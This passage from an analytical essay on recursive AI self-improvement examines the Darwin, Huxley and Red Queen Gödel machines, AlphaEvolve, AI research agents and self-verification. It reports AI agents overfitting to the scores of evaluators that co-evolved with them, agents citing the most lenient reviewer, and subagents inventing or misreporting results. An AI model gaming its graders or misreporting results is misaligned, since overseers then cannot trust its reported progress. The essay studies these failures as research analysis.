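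No finite run of results can show whether growth has an asymptote, because that depends on the entire future course of gains and generation times. Ord adds that near the borderline between growth with an asymptote and growth without one, tiny differences decide the outcome, but measurements of intelligence are rough and noisy.

### Small experiments and full-size models

Some of the minimum time comes from having to test ideas at full size. Researchers normally try a new training method on a small model, because training a large one takes months and a lot of computing power. But the method that works best on a small model may not work best on a large one.

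Suppose, again with invented figures, that a small model has an error rate of 10% with an old method and 8% with a new one. Each hundredfold increase in training computing multiplies the old method's error rate by 0.5 and the new method's by 0.7. A model trained with a hundred times as much computing then has an error rate of 5% with the old method and 5.6% with the new one. Choosing the method that did better on the small model would therefore give worse results on the larger one, even though the small test measured both error rates exactly.

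Researchers can guard against this by running experiments at several sizes and following the trend. At ten times the original computing, the old method's error would be 7.1% and the new method's 6.7%. The new method's lead would have shrunk from 2 points to 0.4, a clear sign that the lines will soon cross. But by the formula used earlier, detecting a 0.4-point difference takes about 70,000 questions per system if each system gets separate questions. This approach also relies on the trend continuing, and past some size it may not.

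In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) use an economic model to examine whether a sudden abundance of AI researchers could speed up progress if computing for experiments stayed fixed. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, more thinking can make up for scarce computing, for example through better-designed experiments, and an explosion driven by software alone is plausible. If it is below 1, the shortage of computing for experiments limits progress even with many more researchers.

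They estimated the elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using two versions of the model. The version that counts computing power gave 2.58, well above 1. The version that counts near-frontier experiments, which are close in size to the best current models and become more expensive as those models grow, gave −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, no number of extra researchers could improve the algorithms without more near-frontier experiments.

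The number of near-frontier experiments in the model is

E = x × (research computing / training computing).

The factor x represents how much researchers can learn from smaller runs. If they can reliably extrapolate from experiments a thousandth of full size, x is 1,000, and the budget for one full-size experiment covers a thousand useful small ones. x therefore depends on how well small experiments predict full-size results. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed x, however large, does not change the conditions for an explosion. An AI that kept getting better at learning from small experiments would keep raising x, and could ease the bottleneck. Whitfill and Wu also note that algorithms suited to GPT-2 may be bad for GPT-4, but they leave this effect out of their model.

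The data are too limited to show which of the two versions is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu lacked reliable figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong. Still, the contrast between 2.58 and −0.10 shows how much may depend on whether small experiments predict the results of large ones.

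### Rough tests and slow ones

Slow checking usually limits the speed of a self-improvement loop before it stops the loop. This is an inference from these works, and none of them draws it. Suppose a round takes five months for design, four for building and one for checking. If AI makes design and building a thousand times faster but cannot shorten the checking, a round still takes just over a month. If each round improves capability by 10%, growth rises from about 12% a year to roughly a tripling every year. Speeding up design further would barely shorten the round, because checking already takes up nearly all of it.

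A developer in this position can also check less carefully. The next table shows the same ten candidates, on the assumption that a week of testing has an error of 2 points and that four times as much testing halves the error. The developer tests all ten at once and always adopts the top scorer.

| Length of test | True gain per year if building takes 12 weeks | True gain per year if building takes 1 day |
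|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.2 | 52 |
| 1 week | 2.8 | 31 |
| 4 weeks | 3.5 | 14 |
| 16 weeks | 2.6 | 4.4 |

A month of testing is worthwhile when building is slow, because a wrong choice wastes a quarter's work. When building takes a day, the quickest and least accurate test in the table produces the most progress, even though each round gains only 0.29 points. So even if a critic is right that a fast-moving laboratory cannot be evaluating its systems properly, the laboratory may be improving them faster because it spends less time on testing.

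Rough tests can easily lose their advantage. If the average candidate lowers ability by 0.3 points, a loop with one-day tests loses slightly more ability than it gains, and the week-long test becomes the best of the four, at about 18 points a year. A loop with one-day tests also makes 182 selections a year, so it has far more chances to exploit a fault in the scoring or overfit a test it has seen too often. In these cases, poor measurement can stop or reverse progress.

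Some checks take a long time even when a rough answer would do. If it takes two years to learn whether a research direction was worthwhile, and nothing measurable sooner predicts the answer better than chance, then a self-improvement loop that depends on choosing good research directions takes at least two years per round.

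## Self-improvement loops that are scored by a test

Programmers can often check a change to a program within minutes by running tests. This helps explain why the leading self-improving systems of 2025 and 2026 work mainly on software, including their own code. Such a system proposes a change, tries the changed version on tasks with known answers and uses the score to decide what to build on next. Unlike Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, it doesn't need a proof that a change will help before making it.

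### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code. A coding agent is a language model plus a scaffold that lets it read, write and run programs. The agent edits only the scaffold, which contains its tools, instructions and way of working through a task. The language model never changes.

The system keeps an archive of agents, which starts with a single simple one. Each iteration has four steps:

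1. The system picks a parent from the archive. It favors agents that score well and have few children so far, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent examines the records of its own attempts at the benchmark and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child takes the benchmark. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

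Zhang and colleagues scored their agents on two benchmarks. SWE-bench tasks require changes to existing Python projects, while Polyglot tasks mostly involve writing a single-file program in one of several languages. After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks in the sample, up from 20.0%. A separate run on Polyglot raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better tools for viewing and editing files. They had also changed their own code to make several attempts at a task and have another language model pick the best one, so part of the improvement was a new evaluator inside the agent.

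The scores were imprecise. If an agent can solve half of all such tasks, its score on a random 60 has a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested in stages. Each agent first got 10 tasks, and those that could still edit code got 50 more. On SWE-bench, agents that solved over 40% of these and ranked in the top two were tested on 200 tasks, which reduces the standard deviation to about 3.5 points.

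The Polyglot run looks like a case of the optimizer's curse. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, a gain of 24 points. The gain on the full benchmark was 16.5 points, so about two thirds of the apparent improvement was real.

Some of the improvement also carried over to tests that the loop had never used. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the original agent's score. The best agent from the Polyglot run improved less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% against the original agent's 20.0%. The search had used the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Zhang and colleagues replaced it with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved scaffold solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks and the original scaffold solved 19.0%. Some of the loop's improvements were therefore not specific to one benchmark, though all these tests were about coding.

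The study also included a version in which the original agent did all the editing, to test whether self-modification mattered. Its gains soon tapered off, while the full system kept improving. This is the best evidence in the study that the process was recursive, because it suggests that the improved agents were also better at making improvements. A third version had no archive and always modified its latest working agent, so one bad change made later progress harder. In the full system, two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their own parents, so a rule that kept only improvements would have cut off that lineage.

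A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, with two agents in progress at a time and each taking roughly eight hours. Zhang and colleagues do not know whether the agents would have kept improving in a longer run.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin machine is built on the assumption that a better score on coding tasks means a better ability to improve itself, since improving itself is a coding task. Schmidhuber and the other builders of a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, found that this assumption often fails. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) summarizes their finding that an agent's own success rate poorly predicts what its descendants achieve. For example, an agent might score well because of a special trick, while its tangled code makes further changes difficult.

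The Huxley machine therefore chooses parents by a measure called clade metaproductivity. In biology, a clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants. The measure pools their results:

CMP = S / (S + F),

where S counts the tasks that the agent and all its descendants have solved and F counts the tasks they have failed. The following figures are invented.

| Agent | Its own results | Results of its descendants | CMP |
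|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 of 60 | 60 of 200 | 34.6% |
| B | 24 of 60 | 110 of 200 | 51.5% |

Agent B is the better parent even though A has the better score. The system does not always choose the branch with the highest CMP, because some branches have few results. Instead, it draws a random value for each branch from the range that the branch's results make plausible, then expands the branch with the highest draw. A branch with few results has a wide range, so it sometimes gets the highest draw.

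EURISKO's second kind of worth, which measured how useful an idea was for finding further ideas, served a similar purpose. The Huxley machine judges each version by the descendants that exist so far, which partly answers the LessWrong critic's objection that version 2 must be judged by how well it builds version 3, and so on without end. Its builders proved that, under certain assumptions, a system with access to the true value of this measure for every agent could act as a Gödel machine within a fixed search budget. The real system can only estimate the value by building and testing descendants. A new agent has no descendants, so at first its own score is the only evidence about it.

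The Huxley machine outperformed earlier self-improving coding agents on SWE-bench and Polyglot while using less processor time. But its only measure of improvement is still benchmark performance, taken over more generations, so Goodhart's law applies to it too.

*Hyperagents* (2026) addresses another limit of the Darwin machine, which uses a fixed, handcrafted step to turn an agent's test results into instructions for the next change. The agent can therefore become a better programmer without changing how it looks for improvements. A hyperagent can edit that step too, and can work on tasks other than coding.

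### AlphaEvolve and the work of writing an evaluator

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, improves programs that people give it. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies it to a method of computing on encrypted data, describes the workflow. A programmer supplies instructions, a first version of the code and an evaluator. Language models then propose changes, and the system compiles and scores each new program. It returns only the top-ranked correct programs to its database for further changes. The ranking also preserves some variety so that the programs do not all converge on one approach too early.

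AlphaEvolve has worked in different fields because its evaluator can measure whatever the evaluator's author can specify. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) lists applications to data-center scheduling, simpler circuits for AI chips, more efficient training of language models and mathematical problems. But it notes that the method only works for tasks a machine can grade, and that complex biology, clinical medicine and social science often lack evaluators that are cheap, clear and accurate.

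Even in mathematics, where a computer can often check a proposed solution, designing the evaluator may take a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that best led it to valid solutions. Even these experts could not write down exactly what they wanted at the start, and they learned it partly from seeing what the system did with their earlier attempts.

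Checking also takes computing time. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), each evaluation has a fixed time budget, so the total processor time for evaluation rises in proportion to the number of calls to the language model. A generator that finds good programs in half as many attempts would halve that time, but a faster generator that merely produces more attempts would increase it.

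### An evaluator that improves too

The Red Queen Gödel Machine is a system meant to overcome the limits of a fixed evaluator. It is named after the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, the idea that species must keep adapting because their competitors do. In an online article, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues report that long searches with a fixed evaluator stalled. Once all the candidates were strong, the scores no longer showed which was best.

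In one experiment, an AI agent wrote scientific papers, and an AI reviewer that never changed decided which to accept. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 papers in the validation set. The researchers had tested reviewers on a collection of human-written papers, half of them accepted and half rejected. A reviewer that accepts every paper can't be used to tell which of two writers is better, even if the difference is large.

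Iacob and colleagues conclude that an agent can only get as good as the test that scores it. This is slightly overstated, because the Darwin machine's agents also improved on tests that the loop never used. A test limits how long selection can continue, but the ability an agent has gained by then may extend beyond the test.

In the Red Queen machine, each entry in the archive is a workspace containing agents that do the tasks, agents that evaluate the results, and a meta-agent that edits the code of all of them, including its own. During the search, the evaluators stay fixed for long periods and may change only at short checkpoints between them.

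Between checkpoints, one frozen evaluator judges all the work of a given kind, so that scores are comparable. Meanwhile, the search produces new versions of the evaluator and tests them against ground truth. It compares paper reviewers' verdicts with real accept or reject decisions on human-written papers, and proof graders' marks with those of human graders. Nobody knows the right verdict on a paper that an AI has just written, so the system uses the many verdicts on older papers to choose a reviewer, which it then uses to choose a writer.

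At a checkpoint, a challenger replaces the current evaluator only if it does better on this ground truth. Iacob and colleagues compare cautious estimates instead of raw scores. If an evaluator has been right S times and wrong F times, its rating is

5th percentile of Beta(1 + S, 1 + F).

The Beta distribution shows how plausible each possible accuracy is, given the results so far. A reviewer's rating is the 5th percentile of this distribution, so there is a 95% chance that its true accuracy is higher. Suppose the current reviewer has judged 80 of 100 papers correctly and a challenger 9 of 10. The challenger's raw score is higher, at 90% against 80%, but its rating is only about 64%, against about 73% for the current reviewer. The challenger therefore has to judge more papers accurately before it can replace the current reviewer.

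If each estimate is within η of the evaluator's true score on the ground truth, replacing an evaluator can lower that score by at most 2η, similar to the 2Δ in Mittal and Gupta's guarantee for a sealed audit. If evaluators are compared exactly on a fixed set of 100 equally weighted papers, each new evaluator must judge at least one more paper correctly than the one it replaces, so there can be at most 100 replacements.

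After the evaluator is replaced, the system deletes every score that depended on the old one. It keeps the agents, their work, and scores from other sources such as executable tests. If it kept the old scores, it would still rank agents partly by the old evaluator's judgments. In a control run without deletion, the ranking hardly changed after a replacement. With deletion, the ranking changed permanently, although the strongest line of agents survived.

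Deletion means the system has to score old work again. To limit this rescoring, it doubles the interval between checkpoints each time. With a budget of 12,288 evaluations, this takes at most about 24,600 repeat scorings per evaluator. Rescoring everything after each evaluation would take about 75 million.

### Papers that AI reviewers like

Iacob and colleagues compared writers by having each one produce 100 papers and submitting them to four AI reviewers. The baseline writer came from a search that combined the methods of the Huxley machine and *Hyperagents* but kept its evaluator fixed. The table shows the percentage of papers each reviewer accepted.

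| Reviewer | Baseline writer | Red Queen writer at similar cost | Best Red Queen writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Hyperagents | 12 | 43 | 40 |
| Baseline search | 64 | 81 | 86 |
| Red Queen | 10 | 29 | 31 |
| Mean | 21.8 | 38.8 | 40.5 |

The last reviewer came from the same search as the Red Queen writers, so those writers may have learned to get high scores from it. Without that reviewer, the means are still 25.7%, 42.0% and 43.7%, so most of the advantage remains. Finding the best writer cost about five times as much as finding the one in the middle column, but the difference between their means is well within the margin of error.

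The reviewers disagree so much that the mean is a poor measure of the papers' quality. One reviewer accepted 64% of the baseline writer's papers, and another accepted 1%. The comparison may also have disadvantaged the baseline, because its fixed evaluator appears to have been the Sakana reviewer, and a reviewer that rejects 99% of papers gives almost as little guidance as one that accepts them all. If so, some of the Red Queen machine's advantage may come from having a suitably strict reviewer, and a well-chosen fixed reviewer could provide the same benefit.

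No human expert judged the papers, and there is reason to distrust the AI reviewers. The baseline search's reviewer accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. When Iacob and colleagues replaced a reviewer, they tried to correct this bias by rewarding its successors for rejecting the AI-written papers it had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30% of both AI-written and human-written papers. Its accuracy on human-written papers was 80%, compared with 88% for the baseline's reviewer.

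This method counts every paper in the collection as deserving rejection, which nobody has established. If a few of them were good, the new reviewer lost credit for accepting them. Equal acceptance rates would be right only if the two groups of papers were equally good, and the experiment does not show whether they were.

### Mixed results in proofs and code

The gains were smaller for mathematical proofs. Three AI graders marked solutions to 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad on a scale from 0 to 7. The best Red Queen prover had a mean score of 4.33, compared with 4.07 for a human-designed system and 3.73 for the baseline. But the human-designed system earned full marks more often, on 55.0% of the proofs compared with 48.3%. The standard errors were about 0.4 points, so 20 problems are too few to separate these means. When its cost was closer to the baseline's, the Red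 Queen prover only matched the baseline.

One of the three graders had evolved together with the prover. It gave full marks to 60% of the best Red Queen prover's proofs, while the other two gave full marks to 40% and 45%. This grader also agreed best with human marks, so it may have recognized correct proofs that the others missed. But the prover may have adapted to what this grader rewarded, and the data do not show which explanation is right. Without this grader, the prover's mean score falls to 4.03, just below the human-designed system's 4.08.

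In coding, ordinary tests already show whether a program works, and the Red Queen machine added an AI code reviewer to them. In the final test on Polyglot, it scored 71.7% against the baseline's 69.9%, a difference of three tasks out of 166, and used 1.35 to 1.72 times fewer tokens. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software engineering tasks, it scored 82.1% against 75.0%, a difference of only two tasks out of 28.

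The code reviewer may have contributed little to the DeepSWE result. The search replaced it eleven times, and only the last reviewer could usefully distinguish good patches from bad ones, while every earlier one accepted more than 80% of the patches that failed the tests. The winning coder had already appeared after the third replacement. Iacob and colleagues offer another explanation that fits these facts better. In this run, 83% of the accepted code changes affected parts that the coder and the reviewer shared, so an edit meant for one could also help the other.

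The researchers also changed the tasks instead of the evaluator. Agents designed rewards for training a simulated four-legged robot to walk, and after a while the researchers put obstacles in its path. They then had the best agents design rewards for jumping, which the search had never scored. All five searches with changing tasks led to a robot that jumped, compared with three of five searches with fixed tasks. Five runs of each kind is a small sample, but the experiment tested transfer without relying on an AI judge.

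Iacob and colleagues call these early results from short runs and say they have not yet tested at scale whether the benefit builds up over a longer search. They also acknowledge that the evaluators may drift if the ground truth is biased or noisy, and that even good ground truth limits them to the distinctions it already contains. To go beyond those, the search needs additional objectives, such as the penalty for accepting AI-written papers.

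### A speed test for training code

A score with no fixed maximum avoids one of these problems. Anthropic asks its models to speed up code that trains a small AI model, and scores them by how many times faster the code runs than the original. By the company's figures, the speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. These results show how the models' ability has grown, but they come from successive Claude models working on the same task, not from successive rounds of a loop.

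How much a model can speed up code depends on how inefficient the original code was. A 52-fold speed-up is possible only if about 98% of the original running time was avoidable. Engineers at AI companies have already spent years tuning the code for their largest training runs, so the same model may speed up that code far less. Even where the speed-up carries over, it shortens only part of a development round.

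### Which of these loops are recursive

The Darwin, Huxley and Red Queen machines are recursive in design, because the agents they improve also produce the next changes. Hyperagents are recursive too, and can also edit their own method of looking for improvements. AlphaEvolve mostly improves other products. When it produces a better training method or chip, it may speed up the development of the language models that a later version will use, but that loop involves the whole company and takes much longer than a round of AlphaEvolve. Anthropic's speed test measures an ability that such a loop would need.

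A recursive design does not guarantee that progress will feed on itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* expresses the condition as a reproduction number, like the one that epidemiologists use for infections:

R = χa / σ.

In the formula R = χa/σ, a is how much a gain in research ability raises the productivity of later research, χ is the share of that benefit that survives development and reaches the successor, and σ is how quickly further progress becomes harder. If a unit of improvement would raise later productivity by 30%, half of this benefit survives, and the remaining problems become 20% harder, then R is 0.5 × 0.3 / 0.2 = 0.75. Because R is below 1, the effect of each gain fades over successive rounds. When R is above 1, gains amplify each other. Fast progress alone does not show that R is above 1, since a company can also progress quickly by spending more.

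None of the experiments measured *R*. The Darwin machine's comparison with a fixed editor shows that *a* was probably above zero, but not that the gains were large enough to overcome the growing difficulty. The Red Queen machine's best DeepSWE coder was the last in a line of five versions, only three of which changed any code. Those three changes affected the coder or the reviewer, and none improved the meta-agent that made them. Even with a high score, a line this short is weak evidence that an explosion was starting.

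The language models also stayed fixed in all these searches. A better scaffold helps a model use the abilities it has, and this can matter a great deal, as the jump from 19.0% to 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows. But Zhang and colleagues say that the underlying model limits their system, and they leave it to future work to let an agent rewrite the code that trains the model. That would make each round much slower and more expensive than eight hours of editing and testing.

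### How good the tests had to be

None of these systems needed a numerical measure of general intelligence, and the Darwin machine did not even need a reliable way to tell which of two agents was better. It worked with scores that were often off by several points, and it built on agents that had scored worse than their parents. This is good evidence that meeting the selection requirement is enough for a loop to make progress, at least for a few dozen rounds on tasks that a computer can check. These results count against the claim that self-improvement cannot begin without a reliable comparison of whole systems.

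The Huxley machine adds a complication, because a benchmark doesn't directly measure the quality that a self-improving loop most needs to select for. Selecting agents by their own scores still worked, but less efficiently. The loop could select better by waiting for evidence from later generations, but this would require building and testing more agents.

The Red Queen machine comes closer to meeting the comparison requirement, but only for its evaluators. It chooses agents by rough and partly random methods, but requires good evidence before it replaces an evaluator. The stricter standard makes sense because a bad agent wastes effort on one branch, while a bad evaluator can misdirect every branch until the next checkpoint. A self-improving system may therefore need to measure much more accurately in a few places than in the rest of its work.

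All of these loops depend on tests or judgments that existed before the search began. A program better than anything the test writers could produce will still pass executable tests, as long as it does what the tests check. Past decisions to accept or reject papers are less useful for judging superhuman work. If human referees wrongly rejected an excellent paper, an AI reviewer would lose a point for recognizing its quality.

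## AI research where no test gives the score

The self-improving coding systems of 2025 and 2026 could get a score whenever they needed one by running a test or consulting past verdicts. A researcher with an open question usually has neither, and part of the work is deciding what would count as an answer. To take over AI research, AI systems would have to judge for themselves whether a project is going well.

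People also find research quality hard to judge. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent some of its submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half the accepted papers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite these experiments as a reason not to rely on blind peer review to measure AI researchers. AI-written papers are also cheap to produce, so a developer can submit many and report only the acceptances. If each bad paper has a 10% chance of getting in, a developer who submits twenty has an 88% chance of at least one acceptance.

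### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues used a method they call shadow evaluation. They give an AI agent the main research question of a good paper that is not yet public, then ask the paper's authors to review what the agent writes. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have already spent months on the question.

They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One studied the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other studied how to detect when a model for tabular data is receiving data unlike what it was built for. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw. Each agent had six days, including a one-day extension, $3,000 of language model credit, additional computing credit, and web access.

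The agents did nearly all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and the researchers had to fix only one fault in the scaffold. The agents' first ideas resembled ones the human authors had tried, but the agents soon gave them up after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

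The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper on tables, objected that the agent had concluded no such signal could work after trying a few without success. Both reviewers found the writing very hard to follow but found a few minor results interesting.

To check whether the model or the scaffold had caused the failure, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on tables using GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent did better in that it found a real dataset to work with. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test its preferred solution properly. It also failed to make a novel contribution.

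### Finding faults and fixing them

Each agent could send its draft to a subagent that saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form, and to three outside AI reviewing tools. In fifteen rounds of revision, the subagents never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the faults that the experts raised later. The agent's own reviewer called the main personality traits in the personas paper "hand-picked" and "the friendliest possible case" before the human reviewer complained that they seemed hand-picked. In the paper on tables, the AI reviewer pointed out that the failure of six hand-designed statistics did not establish the general conclusion, and Nguyen made the same objection.

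The agents were much worse at correcting these faults. When a review challenged the basis of the study, they narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of designing a better experiment. They rarely handed the question to a new subagent that knew nothing of the failed approach, although they could have.

Poor measurement caused some of this failure to correct. An agent needs to know how serious a fault is to decide whether to add a sentence or start again. The AI reviews mixed fatal objections with many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. The subagents' verdicts were also too mild, usually "weak reject" for papers the experts rejected outright. Kirgis and colleagues think harsher, more accurate verdicts might have led the agents to change course.

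Both agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewer, an outside tool that recommended accepting early drafts. The other reviewers were far more critical, but both agents cited the favorable review in their final reports. This resembles the optimizer's curse. If four equally good reviewers make independent errors with a standard deviation of one point, the most favorable of them overrates a paper by about one point on average. The mean of all four has no such bias, and its typical error is half that of a single reviewer.

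Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to get better reviews. The agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. The researchers found five cases of a subagent inventing or misreporting results, and the main agents had caught all of them. The agents could tell whether a particular number was right, but not whether the whole project was worth continuing.

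Both final papers deserved rejection, so it is unclear how good the AI reviewers were. A reviewer that rejects everything would have been right about both, but it would be as useless for selection as the reviewer in the Red Queen experiment that accepted all 75 papers. Running the same tools on the human authors' papers would be a simple first check. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if the tools can tell good research from bad, developers could use them to train better AI researchers. That training would reward the AI researchers for scoring well with the reviewers, which could make the scores a less reliable measure of quality, as Goodhart's law describes. Selection also requires the agent to write at least one good draft, even if the reviewer is perfect.

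### How much two papers can show

The study covered only two research questions. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report that they had failed, which may have pushed them to write up negative results. By the autumn of 2026, companies had released stronger models than the two in the study.

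The study's core team doubts that runaway self-improvement is near. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about the study, they say they do not expect progress on easily checked tasks to lead to an intelligence explosion. The study does not test that opinion. It also does not show how much AI progress depends on open-ended research, and companies may get a long way by steadily improving things they can score.

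Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, ran a different test, InnovationEval, whose result could be scored. It measures whether an AI can discover a new training method as good as one from a recent human paper it has never seen. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The AI systems could choose their own approach, and they ran experiments costing thousands of dollars in computing time. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports early results, in which the best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Owen and Bye conclude that AI cannot yet automate AI R&D but will claim that it can.

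Anyone can train a model with a new method and see how much it improves, so a lack of measurement is not the obvious explanation for the agents' failure. They mainly failed to find a method good enough to be worth measuring. This counts against treating measurement as the only obstacle to automated research. But the agents had a single target. If results like their best ones could be repeated and the gains added up, seven of them would match the human method. An AI that worked fast enough might produce those seven sooner than people could produce another such paper, although small gains often overlap.

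### Agents that questioned their measures

Agents can sometimes notice when a measure is faulty. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, gave an agent 11,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips to find the best mixture of training data for a small model that handles images and text. The agent raised the model's score from 58.8% to 62.8%. It also ran experiments to challenge the company's earlier findings and found flaws in the benchmarks.

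A-EVO-Lab reports that its automated training loop detected that a proxy had become misleading, then made a change that lowered the proxy score while improving results on the external target. That target could reveal the proxy's failure, and the agents writing NeurIPS papers had no such target. Both accounts come from the systems' developers.

At OpenAI, people still do much of the judging. The company's update, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates that agents succeed on their own in 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs. They succeed in only 29% of tasks that involve building environments for training and evaluating models, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article about the update. Agents were therefore weak at work that a self-improving system would need to do to write its own tests.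 OpenAI's researchers also said they were still better than AI at choosing research directions and judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. One of them doubted that this advantage would last.

When AI judges the quality of its work poorly, time is lost even if people are there to judge it instead. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

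### When a model grades its own answers

If no outside score is available, a model can grade its own work. It might produce many answers to a question, keep those it considers right, and train on them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, studied when this helps. They define the generation–verification gap as

gap(f, g) = J(f selected by g) − J(f).

Here f is the model that generates answers, g is the model that verifies them, and J is the average true score. In self-improvement, f and g are the same model. The gap is how much the average true score rises when the verifier decides which answers to keep.

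Suppose a model answers a question 100 times and gets it right 40 times. Acting as verifier, it accepts 32 of the right answers and 18 of the wrong ones. Of the 50 accepted answers, 64% are right, compared with 40% of all the answers, so the gap is 24 percentage points. The gap would be zero if the verifier accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate, and negative if it accepted wrong answers at a higher rate.

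Song and colleagues list three conditions for self-improvement. The model's answers must vary in quality, the verifier must have some ability to identify the better ones, and training must pass the improvement on to the next model. The NeurIPS agents may have met the second condition but not the first, since their drafts varied too little for selection to yield a good one.

The experiments used models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, mostly on mathematics problems with known answers. With nearly every verification method, the smallest models had no positive gap, although they could solve some of the problems. With some methods, the gap as a share of the possible improvement grew steadily with the computing used to train the model, so larger models gained more from checking their own work. When one model checked another's answers, the gap grew with the strength of the verifier and shrank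 with the strength of the generator.

When Song and colleagues repeated the process, the gap fell to about zero within a few rounds, however capable the model was. The answers also became less varied. The earlier example suggests why. If the verifier made new, independent mistakes in every round and training copied the accepted answers perfectly, the share of right answers would rise from 40% to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. But if the verifier accepts the same wrong answers every time, the second round contains only answers it already accepts, so it rejects nothing and the share stays at 64%.

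These were 2024 models without the later training that companies add, and newer ones may keep improving for longer. Combining several verification methods also helped, because they accepted different answers. But Song and colleagues could see the gap close only because they knew the right answers. If a model were working alone, its verifier would approve nearly everything, and those approvals would not show whether the answers were nearly all right.

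### A judge weaker than the system it judges

An AI that builds a better successor has a harder problem, because it must judge a system better than itself. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge weaker than the systems it evaluates can rank them in reverse order of quality.

Suppose a judge gets 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions right and uses its own answers as the answer key. Candidate A gets the same 70 right and 10 more, while candidate B gets those 70 right and 20 more. B is better, with 90 right answers to A's 80. But the judge gives A a score of 90, because A agrees with it on the 70 questions they both get right and the 20 they both get wrong. B scores only 80, because a candidate loses a point for each question that it gets right and the judge gets wrong.

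The complete reversal requires the candidates to get right everything the judge gets right. Real models don't fit this pattern exactly. When Dorner and colleagues had Llama 3 70B judge ten leading models on a multiple-choice test, the resulting ranking was scrambled but not fully reversed.

One remedy is to check some of the judge's verdicts against ground truth, estimate its bias, and correct the rest. Dorner and colleagues asked how many ground-truth labels this can save. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, then even with unlimited free verdicts, a given number of labels is worth at most

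1 / (1 − ρ²)

times as many labels without a judge. They proved that ρ² cannot exceed one half when the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the system it judges. In that case, the judge can at most halve the number of labels needed.

The next table uses invented figures to show how this works for a system that answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. Each row describes a judge's verdicts on the 1,000 answers. The last column shows how many expert labels a developer needs to estimate the system's accuracy as precisely as 1,000 labels would without a judge.

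| Judge's overall accuracy | Right answers accepted, of 900 | Wrong answers rejected, of 100 | Expert labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 800 | 50 | 893 |
| 90% | 800 | 100 | 556 |
| 98% | 891 | 89 | 212 |

The first judge is right 85% of the time but saves only about a tenth of the labels. Of the 150 answers it rejects, 100 are correct. The second judge is as accurate as the system and catches every wrong answer. It is the best possible judge at that accuracy, but the developer still needs more than half the labels. Only the third judge, which is much more accurate than the system, greatly reduces the number of labels needed.

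The theorem assumes that answers are either right or wrong, that developers choose questions at random, and that the estimate must be correct on average for any system. It also assumes that the method uses no further information about which questions the judge gets wrong. In experiments on a multiple-choice test and a chatbot test, the possible saving stayed below a factor of two except when top models judged a much weaker one. Dorner and colleagues point out that the limit also applies to human judges, so replacing the AI with people who are no more accurate would not avoid it.

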